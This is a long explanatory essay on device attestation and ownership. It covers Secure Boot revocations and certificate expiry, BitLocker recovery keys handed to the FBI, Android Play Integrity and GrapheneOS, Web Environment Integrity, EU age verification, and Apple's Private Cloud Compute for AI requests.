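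That default has a sound security reason. People who run only Windows gain nothing from a PC that also accepts every Linux loader Microsoft has signed, and a flaw in any of those loaders puts them at risk. But the burden falls on Linux users, and Microsoft, which set the default, sells the competing system.

### The 2024 revocation

Shared trust makes old mistakes hard to contain. If attackers find a flaw in one distribution's copy of GRUB, they can put that copy on a PC that has never run Linux, and the PC will start it because its firmware trusts the signer. Microsoft and the distributions therefore have to revoke flawed loaders everywhere. After a serious GRUB flaw known as BootHole was discovered in 2020, revoking the affected loaders used about 10 of the 32 kilobytes that firmware typically reserves for the revoked list. At that rate, the list would soon have been full.

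The shim developers gave each component a generation number, which rises after a serious security fix. A short policy sets the lowest acceptable generation for each component. If the minimum for GRUB is 3, shim will not start a copy marked 2. A single entry covers every older copy, so the policy does not have to list each bad file.

On 13 August 2024 Microsoft distributed such a policy through Windows Update because of a GRUB flaw disclosed in 2022. Microsoft said the policy would not apply to dual-boot PCs, which have both Windows and Linux installed, but many received it anyway. When their owners tried to start Linux, they saw the message "Something has gone seriously wrong". Users of Ubuntu, Debian, Linux Mint and other distributions reported the problem, and some installation drives also stopped working.

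Microsoft said its test for dual-boot PCs had missed some customised setups. It left the policy out of the next month's update but did not release a full fix until May 2025. Until then, the published remedy began with turning Secure Boot off in the firmware menu. Owners could recover only because their PCs had this switch, which Microsoft had made optional for manufacturers nine years earlier.

Revoking the old loaders was justified because they were dangerous to both Windows and Linux users. Linux users had a stronger complaint about how it happened. Microsoft had changed which software their PCs would start, even though they weren't using Windows at the time and Microsoft had told them it wouldn't do this.

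### Replacing the 2011 certificates

The certificates behind all this had end dates. Notebookcheck lists three.

| 2011 certificate | What it is for | Expired |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | Authorises changes to the allowed and revoked lists | 24 June 2026 |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | Signs shim and other non-Windows start-up software | 27 June 2026 |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | Signs the Windows bootloader | 19 October 2026 |

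PCs kept starting after the expiry dates, because firmware generally ignores the date when it checks a signature. Software that Microsoft signed earlier still works. But new bootloaders and revocations need signatures from Microsoft's 2023 certificates, so a PC without those certificates can't accept these updates. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) calls this a "degraded security state".

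Replacing the certificates was slow because of the chain of keys. Microsoft could authorise additions to the allowed list with its existing key exchange key, but it needed each PC maker's signature to add a new key exchange key. It also had to write to the firmware of a wide variety of machines, some of which handle such changes badly. According to Microsoft's public log (2026), the January updates brought the new certificates to a first group of "High Confidence" devices, models on which it had good reason to expect success. More devices followed in February. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 and 10 June updates push Secure Boot certificates* (2026) reported that the June updates extended the rollout again, about two weeks before the first deadline.

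The deadlines passed without the mass failures that some owners had feared, but a less visible problem remains. Five days after the October deadline, Maldonado (2026), in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, described PCs that start normally but no longer receive fixes for the start-up process. Pixel Magazine's *Certificados do Secure Boot expiram hoje, vê já o teu Windows* (2026) warned that some PCs would lose protection without notifying their owners, especially older machines that had gone months without firmware updates. Microsoft had added the certificate status to the Windows Security app in April, so owners who know where to look can check it.

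In September, the Windows writer Ed Tittel advised readers to check Secure Boot after each monthly update and repair it when necessary (Tittel (2026), *Post Patch Tuesday Secure Boot Cleanup*). Microsoft's log includes a guide, published on 29 June, for people whose devices are prevented from updating, but it does not record how many PCs lack the new certificates. Without that number, outsiders cannot say that the replacement succeeded, only that it avoided a breakdown.

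Linux users depend on the replacement certificate too. Existing copies of shim still start, but a PC needs the 2023 certificate to accept a copy that carries only the new signature. PCs that never run Windows must get the certificate through a firmware update or their Linux distribution.

Windows Update uses separate certificates to confirm that a PC has reached Microsoft's genuine servers, and a set of these expires on 17 May and 19 June 2027. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) says that monthly updates will handle most devices but that administrators will have to take action for some versions of Windows.

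### Why a disk needs a spare key

Changes to Secure Boot can also lock an owner out of their files. BitLocker seals its key to the start-up measurements, which a new firmware version or a replaced circuit board can alter. BitLocker can't distinguish these changes from an attack, so it requires a recovery key.

The recovery key has 48 digits, in eight groups of six. Each group is a multiple of 11, which helps Windows catch typing errors. Dividing a group by 11 gives a number from 0 to 65,535, which fits in 16 bits, so the eight groups hold 128 bits. That allows about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, far too many to guess, so anyone who wants to read the disk will do better to find a copy of the key.

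BitLocker stores more than one encrypted copy of the key needed to decrypt the disk. The TPM unlocks one copy, and the recovery key unlocks another, regardless of what the TPM has recorded and even if the disk is moved to a different computer. The protection against thieves described earlier therefore works only if they cannot get the recovery key.

### How the recovery key reaches Microsoft

Many people have a recovery key they never asked for, because Windows can automatically turn on device encryption, a simplified form of BitLocker. According to Microsoft's *BitLocker overview* for administrators, Windows encrypts the disk when a new PC is ready for use but leaves the key on it in readable form, so the data is not yet protected. Once an administrator signs in with a Microsoft account, Windows uploads a recovery key to that account, uses the TPM to protect the disk and removes the readable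 key.

With a work or school account, the recovery key goes to the organisation's directory instead. If a PC has only local accounts, which exist on that machine alone, the readable key stays where it is and the data remain unprotected. Windows therefore protects the data automatically only after it uploads the recovery key. Starting with version 24H2 of Windows 11, released in 2024, Microsoft dropped some of the hardware conditions, so more PCs qualify.

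This default protects many people who would otherwise have no encryption, and it helps those who would lose a printed key. Microsoft similarly says that even its largest customers usually prefer to have Microsoft keep their keys. But the default also gives a third party the means to open the disk.

### Keys for the FBI

In January 2026 Forbes reported that Microsoft had given the FBI recovery keys for three laptops. The FBI had a search warrant in a case on Guam, where prosecutors accused seven people of defrauding a pandemic unemployment programme. O'Connor's *Guam PUA fraud case* gives the alleged sum as $1.9 million. Court records show that Microsoft complied on 10 February 2025, and Gizmodo's *Microsoft Reportedly Turned Over BitLocker Encryption Keys to the FBI* describes the handover as the first known case of its kind. By the end of January 2026 the FBI had extracted the contents of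 all three drives and had begun giving copies to the defendants' lawyers.

Nothing in these reports suggests that Microsoft or the FBI broke the law. A judge had approved the search, and the FBI already had the laptops, without which the keys would have been useless. But Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote that people could once mostly assume federal agencies were acting within the law, and that he would not want to be a journalist relying on BitLocker now. He also warned that someone who broke into Microsoft's cloud, or forged a convincing police request, might get the same keys.

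Microsoft told Forbes that it receives about 20 requests for BitLocker keys a year and can't comply when the customer hasn't stored the key in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Enterprise Disclosures to Law Enforcement* reports more than 55,000 legal demands a year, so about one in 2,750 concerns a BitLocker key. But a single key can open everything on a disk, including files that the owner never put in the cloud.

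Outsiders can't check the figure of 20 because Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* does not count BitLocker keys separately. The report lists 27,412 law enforcement requests about consumers for the second half of 2025. Microsoft disclosed content such as emails and files in response to 5.14% of them, or about 1,400. Microsoft says it notifies the people concerned unless the law forbids it, but 32% of the US demands in that period came with a secrecy order.

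The same report says that Microsoft gives no government "our encryption keys". That phrase refers to Microsoft's own keys, not its customers' keys, which the next sentence says Microsoft holds by default in most cases. A reader could easily mistake the first statement for a promise about BitLocker.

### Keeping the key

Microsoft's spokesperson told Forbes that customers were "in the best position to decide" how to manage their keys. Their options depend on the edition of Windows. On the Pro, Enterprise and Education editions, people who manually turn on full BitLocker can choose where to save the key, according to Microsoft's *BitLocker overview* for consumers. They can print it, or save it to a USB drive or a file on another disk. Windows Home has only device encryption, which sends the key to the user's account before protection begins.

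Home users can therefore act only after the upload. The Intercept's *Recently Bought a Windows Computer* (2015) explained how to view the stored keys on Microsoft's website and delete them, after first making another copy. This removes the key from the account, but the user has to trust that Microsoft has kept no copy elsewhere. On Pro, an owner can turn BitLocker off, let the disk decrypt and turn BitLocker on again to get a new recovery key, which can be saved outside the Microsoft account. The old key then no longer unlocks the disk. Home users who want the same assurance need a different encryption program or a more expensive edition of Windows.

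An owner who alone holds the key risks losing it. Microsoft's *Back Up Your BitLocker Recovery Key* warns that the company's support staff can't recreate a lost key. It advises against keeping a printed key, or a USB drive that holds one, with the computer, because a thief could take both. EFF, the digital rights group that published Schoen's report, suggests storing the key in a password manager whose password differs from the computer's.

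People can also accidentally lose access to the recovery key when they leave their Microsoft account. Switching to a local account does not turn encryption off, and the only copy of the key may still be in the old account. In November 2026 Microsoft was testing a reminder to back up the key before switching, according to IT之家's *微软Win11测试新提醒* (2026).

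## Device attestation on Android phones

Android apps can check with Google whether a phone runs an approved operating system, and some won't work if it doesn't. People who replace the operating system on an Android phone can therefore lose access to a banking app, a digital ID or the app that controls their car. People who replace Windows on a computer can usually keep using the same online services.

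Google provides device attestation on Android phones through a service called Play Integrity. It announced the service in 2022 and shut down an older one, SafetyNet, in January 2025, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026).

### What an app asks and what Google answers

Suppose a customer uses a bank's app to send money.

1. The app makes a short fingerprint of the payment and passes it to Google Play services, Google's background software on the phone.
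2. Google Play services gathers evidence about the phone and sends it to Google's servers. On Android 13 and later, this includes a report signed by the phone's secure hardware.
3. Google's servers assess the evidence and return an encrypted verdict.
4. The app forwards the verdict to the bank's server, which has Google decrypt it and confirms that it belongs to this payment.
5. The bank's server makes the payment, asks for more proof of identity or refuses.

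Google is the verifier here, and the bank is the relying party. According to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*, the bank receives a verdict on whether the app is an unmodified copy that Google recognises, whether the customer's account was used to get it from the Google Play store, and whether the phone is a genuine certified device.

Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* defines the three levels of result for the phone as they have stood since May 2025. "Basic" means that the check took place on a physical Android device whose hardware can sign a report about its start-up, whatever system the device is running. "Device" also requires a locked bootloader, which starts only a system whose signature it accepts, and a certified system from the phone's manufacturer. To be certified, a phone must have passed hundreds of Google's compatibility tests and shipped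 with Google's anti-malware software. "Strong" also requires that every part of the system has had a security update within the past year.

By default, an app learns only whether the phone meets the device level, and its developer has to opt in to receive the other two. Google can also change the conditions. When it added the update rule to the strong level, it estimated that strong verdicts would fall by about 14.5%, and it says the rule may change again.

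### Why a patched phone can fail and an old one pass

GrapheneOS is a security-hardened version of Android that runs on Google's Pixel phones. An owner who installs it can relock the bootloader, and the phone's hardware will then report that the system is intact but signed with GrapheneOS's key. The phone still fails the device level, even with the latest security patches, because that level requires a certified manufacturer's system and has no rule about patches.

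| Phone | Basic | Device | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 9 with Google's Android, up to date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pixel 9 with GrapheneOS, up to date | Yes | No | No |
| Certified Android 13 phone, no updates for three years | Yes | Yes | No |
| Certified Android 12 phone, no updates for three years | Yes | Yes | Possible |

The last row looks odd because the update rule applies only to Android 13 and later, so a phone with an older system can get a better verdict than one with a newer system.

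GrapheneOS's *reCAPTCHA mobile verification is bringing the Play Integrity API to desktops* says that Play Integrity accepts phones that have had no patches for ten years but rejects a far more secure system. It concludes that approval really depends on commercial terms. To get certified, a phone maker has to license Google's apps, and GrapheneOS says the licence forces it to include Chrome and accept terms that South Korea and other countries have found illegal.

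GrapheneOS's developers also point out that Google could recognise their system. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* explains how an app can recognise it without Play Integrity, by using the hardware report directly. The report contains a fingerprint of the key that signed the operating system. GrapheneOS publishes the fingerprints for the phones it supports, and a bank can add them to its list of accepted systems. The report also gives the date of the phone's last patch, so the bank could reject out-of-date phones.

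Google defends certification by saying that it makes a phone's software predictable. Google says it can't vouch for the security, privacy or app compatibility of an uncertified phone. It also says that Play Integrity blocks nobody, because each developer decides what to do with a verdict. An app might ask for extra proof of identity on a less trusted phone, or a game might put such phones on a separate server.

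The device level is a reasonable test for one kind of fraud. A criminal running thousands of simulated phones or a doctored copy of a bank's app will tend to fail, while someone with a genuine but unpatched phone will pass. Excluding all unpatched phones would also shut out many people whose manufacturers have stopped sending updates. These reasons justify passing old phones but not failing phones that run GrapheneOS, because their hardware can prove that they are real phones running an unmodified system.

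Google is right that developers decide, but its point resembles Microsoft's claim that PC makers were free to include an off switch for Secure Boot. A bank that accepts the default gets a single yes or no from Google. To admit the small number of customers who use GrapheneOS, the bank has to build a separate check and update its list for every new Pixel.

In 2026 GrapheneOS users reported that Volkswagen's app would no longer let them control their cars. According to Consumer Rights Wiki, the company's support staff replied that the app relied on "certified Android standards" and did not support modified systems.

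GrapheneOS's solution would still leave Google with some control. Google supplies the key in the phone's secure hardware, publishes the certificate that apps use to check the hardware's reports, and maintains the list of revoked keys. The solution also wouldn't help someone who compiles their own version of Android, since no app's list of accepted systems would include its fingerprint. The GrapheneOS developers say services shouldn't restrict people's choice of operating system at all, so their guide is a compromise.

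### Attestation for websites

Websites can't use Play Integrity to check an ordinary browser. On 8 May 2023, *Intent to Prototype* (Wiser, 2023) announced Web Environment Integrity, a feature for Google's Chrome browser that would have filled this gap. A website would ask the browser for a token. An attester, usually part of the operating system, would sign the token to confirm that it trusted the software displaying the page, and the website's server would check the signature.

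Its designers hoped that it would help websites distinguish people from bots, which would reduce advertising fraud and fake reviews. It could also expose cheats in online games and fake login pages that pass a victim's password to the real site. EFF's *WEI?* accepted some truth in these claims but argued that website owners would get most of the benefits while users gave up control. Users can change how a browser describes itself to websites. Under the proposal, they could have withheld the token but not altered it, and a website could have turned away anyone who withheld it.

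Google's engineers knew that sites might use the token to block browsers they disliked. To prevent this, they considered having Chrome randomly withhold the token from a small share of its users. If that share were 5%, a site that required the token would lose those visitors and would probably drop the requirement. EFF doubted this, arguing that some sites would accept the loss. It also noted that Google sells advertising and would earn more from verified clicks if Chrome withheld the token from very few users.

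Mozilla, which makes Firefox, objected that the Web is open to anyone who follows its common standards, and that no single party should decide which devices and browsers get in. Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* made a similar argument. In November 2023 Google's team dropped the proposal and said it would remove the code from Chrome's open-source codebase. It kept a narrower experiment for web pages shown inside Android apps.

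EFF did not want to ban attestation. It suggested that makers of voting machines could use it to check their equipment, and human rights workers to find out whether someone had compromised their phones. In both cases, whoever has the most to lose chooses to run the check.

A related idea returned in April 2026, when Zhen (2026) announced in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* that Google was expanding reCAPTCHA, the tool that asks visitors to prove they are human, to deal with AI agents. If a site suspects an agent of fraud, it can display a QR code for a person to scan with a phone. For example, an agent ordering dinner on a restaurant's website might have to stop until the customer scans the code.

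Google says the check requires a recent version of Google Play services on Android phones. It describes the check as an experimental preview and still offers visual and audio puzzles as an alternative. EFF called the check "every bit as bad as WEI was" and warned that it would make it easier to block people who use Android without Google's software. GrapheneOS acknowledges that the check currently works on its system if the owner installs Google Play, but expects Google to require hardware attestation later. For now, the criticism is mostly about what Google could do next. It will become much stronger if Google removes the puzzles, because someone browsing on a Linux PC would then need an approved phone to use a website that uses the check.

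Sneddon (2026), in *Firefox for Android adding Google Integrity checks*, reported in June that Mozilla was adding Play Integrity support to its Android browser. This doesn't revive the 2023 proposal, since an app can use the service without passing the verdict to websites.

### The European age-verification app

The European Union has paid for an open-source app that lets people prove they are old enough to use a website without revealing their name or date of birth. If the proof were easy to copy, one adult could share it with many children, and a website would have trouble noticing because the proof is anonymous. The app therefore ties each proof to a key in the phone's secure hardware.

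The project's published plans also included Play Integrity and its Apple counterpart, App Attest. In the project's public forum, a user called TheLastProject posted *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, arguing that the integration would deepen Europe's dependence on American companies. In February 2025, users had already asked the developers of the EU's digital identity wallet to remove Play Integrity from the Android version because it kept people with GrapheneOS, other modified systems or older phones from using their digital documents.

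In August 2026 a maintainer of the age app wrote that hardware-bound attestation was a requirement the project could not simply drop. Linuxiac's *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation* (2026) pointed out that storing a key in secure hardware does not require Google to approve the whole phone. The project's specification calls for secure hardware where available, but it doesn't make Play Integrity or App Attest compulsory everywhere. The organisations that release the app may decide whether to use them, so a GrapheneOS user might be able to prove their age in one country but not another.

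The European Commission will also keep a list of compliant apps, and the organisations that issue proofs of age are expected to serve only those apps. Anyone can read the code and build the app, but a copy they build themselves may not get a proof. The project offers no Linux version of the wallet, but people on Linux PCs can scan a website's QR code with a supported phone.

Some European companies want an alternative to Google's check. In March 2026 the phone maker Volla announced UnifiedAttestation, an open-source scheme, with partners including Murena and iodé, which develop versions of Android without Google's services. Android Authority's *No banking apps on your custom ROM?* reports that members would test and certify one another's phones and systems. Volla says an app needs "just a few lines of code" to use the scheme, but each bank would still have to decide to add them.

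GrapheneOS's developers also oppose the scheme, saying that phone makers, whether Google or Volla, shouldn't decide which systems people may use. They have a point about incentives, since the members would be certifying their own partners' products and could be slow to admit a competitor. But a bank that wants assurance must get it from somebody. Having several certifiers would at least let the developers of a rejected system apply elsewhere, if banks accepted more than one.

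### Registering the people who make apps

Play Integrity lets apps reject phones. Google will also block some apps from phones through its developer verification programme. Android has long let people install apps from outside Google Play, but in August 2025 Google announced that certified phones would stop accepting such apps from developers who had not registered with the company. Under its timetable, registration would open to everyone in March 2026, and enforcement would begin in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and extend to other countries from 2027.

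According to Keep Android Open, a campaign against the programme, developers must pay a fee, accept Google's terms, provide government identification, prove that they hold the key that signs their apps, and list the apps' identifiers.

Google's reason for requiring developers to register is fraud. After Google blocks a malicious app, an anonymous criminal can return the next day under another name, and registration would make this harder. Google said it had found more than 50 times as much malware from apps installed from the internet as from apps on Google Play. But Google Play also reviews apps before publishing them, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from knowing who the developers are.

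In November 2025 Google promised an "advanced flow" for experienced users who want to install unregistered apps. The process it described in March 2026 makes the owner turn on developer settings, confirm that nobody is coaching them, restart the phone and wait a day. Keep Android Open's claim that the rule will cover every app and every device "with no opt-out" is therefore too strong.

This is a form of owner override, with a wait to protect against phone scams, which Schoen's proposal did not address. Schoen assumed that an attacker would not be at the keyboard, but a phone scammer persuades the owner to press the buttons, often by claiming that the owner's money is in immediate danger. A day's delay gives the victim time to call the bank. It is a minor inconvenience for experienced users, though it may discourage others who have a good reason to install an app.

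The larger burden may fall on small developers. F-Droid, a store for free software, has called the programme an "existential threat". Volunteers make many of its apps, and some won't want to give Google their identification. The rule would also apply to an app that runs an open-weight model on the phone, if its developer offers it only on a website. People could still choose their model, but the app that loads it would need either a registered developer or an owner patient enough to install it without one.

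Google's rule on apps covers only certified phones, so it doesn't apply to GrapheneOS users, but they may lose access to apps that require Play Integrity. Each measure is easier to defend without the other, because owners who dislike Google's rules on apps can switch systems, and Play Integrity makes switching harder.

### Attestation and identity checks for AI services

Attestation can confirm that a request comes from the real app on a real device. This is useful to companies that offer AI over the internet, because they pay for computing each time someone uses a model. If a stranger's program poses as a developer's app, the developer pays for the stranger's use.

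In *Attestation News*, Tsai (2026) quotes the developer Simon Støvring, who wrote that the arrival of App Attest on Macs with macOS 27 would let him release the "intelligence" features of his app, Canvases, with much more confidence. He is one small developer planning to use attestation, and there is little public evidence about larger AI services. The check happens on a company's servers, so most users would learn of it only if they failed.

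Identity checks are easier to observe. Since 2025 OpenAI has asked some organisations to verify with a government ID before they can use certain advanced models through its API. These checks don't exclude the same people as attestation does. A GrapheneOS user with a passport can pass an ID check, but someone with an approved phone and no accepted ID can't.

### How much fraud the checks prevent

Most published figures on the benefits come from Google, which has said that apps using Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. Google tells developers in *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* (Elliott and Lynch, 2025) that the service confirms requests come from an unmodified app that Google Play installed on a certified phone. If "unauthorised" means any use outside those conditions, it can include honest customers on GrapheneOS, and part of the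 reduction would come from locking them out. Zhen reports a 51% average reduction in account takeovers, but that figure covers the whole fraud platform, which also analyses logins and payments.

The burden on users is also hard to measure. When Google tightened the device level in 2025, it estimated that about 0.4% of verdicts would change. That would be about 4,000 results a day for an app that makes a million daily checks, but the estimate does not show how many of those were fraudulent. It also leaves out people who were already failing the check and people who wanted another operating system but stayed with Google's because of their bank.

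A bank can respond to a failed verdict by asking for additional verification instead of ignoring the verdict or refusing service. Google itself suggests this for phones it can't vouch for. The extra step would still hinder fraudsters, and a GrapheneOS customer who completed it could keep both the phone and the account.

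## Apple's Private Cloud Compute, where the server proves itself to the user's device

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that are too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The device won't send PCC a request unless the server shows that it is running software from a public list of releases. This reverses the arrangement in Play Integrity, which makes a phone prove itself to a company.

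Apple's iMessage servers only pass messages along, so they can carry text they can't decrypt. A server that runs an AI model, for example to summarise someone's emails, needs the text in readable form. Homomorphic encryption allows computing on data without decrypting it, but in 2024 it was still too slow for large models at this scale, according to the security firm Trail of Bits.

With most cloud AI, the user depends on the operator's promise not to keep or read the data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the June 2024 post that introduced the system, pointed out that outsiders generally can't check such promises. A new version of a service might start logging private data by mistake, and no researcher could tell.

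### From request to reply

Suppose a woman asks her iPhone to summarise two years of letters from her divorce lawyer, and the model on the phone can't do it.

1. The phone puts together a request containing the letters, her instruction and the name of the model it wants.
2. It asks PCC for servers through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address. PCC suggests a small group of servers that are probably free.
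3. Each server presents a certificate for its encryption key and a signed measurement of all the software it is running.
4. The phone looks for each measurement in the public log of PCC releases and rejects any server whose software isn't listed.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the remaining servers can open it.
6. One of them decrypts the letters, returns a summary and deletes the data.

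If no server passes the phone's check, the letters stay on the phone and the owner gets an alert. Apple says the cause is probably an outage or a connection problem, and very rarely an attack. Features that run on the phone itself keep working.

The phone can't observe the deletion in the last step, so it relies on the server running published software that researchers can examine. PCC servers have no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging. They also generate a new random key for their storage at every restart, which makes any data left there from before unreadable.

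### Hiding whose request it is

Apple also wanted to prevent an attacker who had captured one server from steering a particular person's requests to it. The equipment that suggests servers therefore receives no information identifying the user. If PCC had 1,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request to 10 of them, the attacker could read about 1 request in 100 and couldn't choose whose.

But Apple still has to keep unauthorized people from using its servers for free. It does this with single-use tokens and blind signatures, which let Apple sign a token without seeing it. In a toy version, Apple signs a number by raising it to the seventh power and taking the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it, dividing by 33 again, and confirming that the remainder is the original number.

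The phone chooses the token 5 and a secret number, 2. It cubes the 2 and multiplies by 5 to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. Apple signs the 7, and the result is 28. The phone then multiplies 28 by 17 and divides by 33 again, which leaves 14. This cancels the secret number because 2 × 17 leaves 1. Cubing 14 gives 2,744, which leaves 5, so 14 is a valid signature on the token. During signing, Apple saw only 7 and 28. When 5 and 14 arrive with a request, Apple knows that it signed the token but can't tell which phone it signed it for. Real keys are hundreds of digits long.

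### What the public log adds

Apple's signature on the server software would not protect the woman from Apple, which could validly sign a version that copied her letters. But her phone accepts only software in the log, so Apple would have to list that version where anyone could see it.

Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove one without detection. As with the TPM's registers, the log's current fingerprint depends on every earlier entry, so a deletion changes it. The log arranges its fingerprints in a tree, so a phone can confirm one entry among 1,000 using about ten fingerprints instead of the whole list.

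The log contains fingerprints of each release, and Apple may publish the software itself later. It promised to do so within 90 days of the log entry, or when the related software updates come out if that is sooner. A harmful release could therefore run for weeks before outsiders could study it. They would eventually have the evidence, a strong deterrent for a company that sells privacy, but too late to help the first people affected.

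### What outsiders can check

Since October 2024, anyone with a suitable Mac has been able to download PCC's releases and run them in a virtual machine, a simulated computer. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that researchers can send requests to demonstration models, alter the software and check that the log is consistent. Apple has also published source code for some important parts, including the code on the phone that enforces the check against the log, under a restrictive licence. Researchers have to study the rest as machine code, which is much slower.

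Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple Private* (Belfiore, August 2026) reported that the researcher Drinor Selmanaj had received $150,000 for a flaw that exposed data connected with AI requests.

The hardware is much harder to check. A virtual machine only imitates the server's security chip. Apple says it takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, and that an outside observer monitors the checks when the server reaches the data centre. An independent auditor reports every quarter on how Apple installs and protects the servers, but Apple notes that the auditor gives no assurance about the AI services themselves.

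Apple also issues the certificates that identify genuine servers. Trail of Bits called the design excellent in *PCC* (2024) but warned that its guarantees to users were limited because "Apple effectively owns the attestation keys". A researcher can confirm that the published software deletes letters after summarising them, but has to trust Apple that the machine that received the letters is a genuine PCC server.

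Apple's software also determines what leaves the phone, which might be three relevant letters or the full two years of them. The owner can export a record of the requests sent to PCC, but Apple's software writes that record.

### Siri on Google's servers

Until 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. MacRumors (2026) reported that on 8 June 2026 the company announced some requests would go to Google Cloud. The change came with Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant that Apple has kept off iPhones in the EU.

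Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple built its new models with the technology behind Google's Gemini. In Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026), an Apple executive said the largest, AFM Cloud Pro, is about as good as Google's leading models. The Next Web put its size at 1.2 trillion parameters. Simple requests stay on the device, harder ones go to Apple's servers, and the most demanding, such as those that require an agent to use several tools, go to Google's servers. Google's servers have Nvidia graphics processors, Intel processors and a Google security chip.

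Apple's devices still accept only software that Apple has approved, wherever it runs. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google machine in the system. For components that could leak user data, attestation must use hardware from at least two independent companies. This arrangement would be harder for a single company to subvert than Apple's original one, in which Apple made the chip, certified it and signed the software. But the machines are now housed by Google, which sells advertising and has its own assistant.

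Not all the protections were in place at the start. Apple said it would phase them in during the summer preview, publish all the software and give selected researchers access to live servers. That access would let the researchers study real hardware, which they can't do with the virtual machine.

Users get some notice of the change. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* reported in July that certain features, such as generating shapes in Apple's office apps, ask permission before sending data to Google Cloud.

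Apple's 2024 promise that PCC would delete a user's data after each response has also become more complicated. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company documents, recorded new chapters on agents in Apple's PCC security guide. One describes an agent that handles longer conversations using "bounded cross-request state", meaning that it carries a limited amount of information from one request to the next. An assistant needs some memory to hold a conversation, but researchers now have to check how much information the agent keeps and when it deletes it.

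### Google's Private AI Compute

In November 2025 Google announced a similar service for its own assistant features, Private AI Compute, which also processes requests on isolated servers that the device checks first. The main difference is that outsiders can examine less of Google's service. According to *OpenPcc* (2026), a proposal for an open system of this kind, the privacy of Google's service is difficult to verify because its code is closed and Google offers no compiled copy to inspect. The same paper treats Apple's design as the state of the art. In September 2026 Google moved further from the original idea of keeping nothing. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory that would let an assistant remember a user across devices, as Pogorelec (2026) also reported in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory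 that follows users*. Someone could then start a task on a phone and finish it on a laptop, but unlike with a server that keeps nothing, they would have to know who can unlock the stored memory and whether deleting it really works.

### Can attestation restrain the owner of the server?

Both companies' services depend on hardware that isolates data from the rest of the machine during processing, an approach called confidential computing. NVIDIA, whose processors Apple uses on Google Cloud, says that with this approach "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at users' conversations.

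Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* argues that such claims go too far. An old rule of computer security holds that a computer is no longer yours once an attacker has unrestricted physical access to it, and a cloud company has that access to every server it runs. Its isolated programs also often share parts of the chip with other software, and researchers have repeatedly found leaks as a result. In the author's view, attestation works best when the user owns the hardware. A security key can prove that a secret has never left it because its owner is the person with physical access. In a data centre, attestation can prove narrower claims, such as that a particular version of a program ran, but it can't guarantee that a determined operator sees nothing.

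Apple anticipated much of this criticism. It says it does not rely on confidential computing alone, and it assumes that a skilled attacker may extract data from a server. It tries to make an attack on many servers expensive and easy to notice, and an attack on one server useless for targeting a particular person. The same Unmitigated Risk post cites PCC as the most prominent example of combining attestation with a public log, which together are useful when the operator might be the attacker. The criticism therefore applies most to the advertising and to services that offer attestation without publishing their software.

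For an ordinary user, PCC is best compared with a cloud service that offers only a privacy policy. In the BitLocker case, Microsoft could give the FBI recovery keys because it had stored them. By contrast, if PCC works as described, Apple has no copy of last month's request to hand over. A government could instead order Apple to sign software that records future requests, but the phones would accept it only if it appeared in the log.

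Matthew Green, who criticised Microsoft's storage of those keys, thinks PCC is probably good enough to keep Apple and Google out of users' data. But on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), he worries about what happens to the data after the model has processed it privately. An agent planning a business dinner needs the information that one guest, Mike, is allergic to Szechuan pepper, but the same messages may also reveal that he is having an affair. If the agent sends a search engine thirty facts about the guests, the search company learns them however well the server protected the messages. Green adds that whoever writes the agent's instructions could also make it report its user to the government, and encryption would not prevent this.

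One reader replied, without giving sources, that Apple's agents have no direct internet access and use Apple's own index of the web. That would close the route through the search engine. But Siri still has to book the table, probably through an app on the phone, and the app would learn whatever Siri told it. Keeping the model on the phone wouldn't solve this either, as Chung and Badhe (2026) argue in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, an audit of AI features built into operating systems.

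### Attestation for users, with Apple's key

Willman, the Palladium engineer, had imagined a shop whose customers could verify that its computer would delete their addresses. PCC comes close to this. It also avoids Schoen's main complaint about attestation, that it treats a computer's owner as an attacker, because here the potential attacker is Apple and the phone's owner gets the report. An owner override on the server would defeat this protection, as it would have in Willman's shop.

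| | Play Integrity | Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Machine that proves itself | The customer's phone | Apple's or Google's server |
| Party that relies on the proof | A bank or other app developer | The user's device |
| Company that approves the software | Google | Apple |
| Result of a failed check | The developer may refuse the customer | The device doesn't send the request |

The third row is the weak point for users. The check protects the woman with the lawyer's letters, but Apple controls it. Apple signs both the server software and the operating system that decides which servers to trust, so an update could loosen the check on every iPhone. Researchers might notice, since they can examine the phone's software too, but the woman couldn't install the update and keep the old rule.

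She also can't make the check stricter or change which servers it accepts. If a university ran the published PCC software on its own machines, her phone would not use them. A phone could in principle let its owner add a server or require a second signature from an independent reviewer before trusting a new release. Doctorow distinguishes devices whose makers choose the trusted signers from devices whose owners do, and Apple's are the first kind.

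## Permissions and containers for AI agents on Macs and Windows PCs

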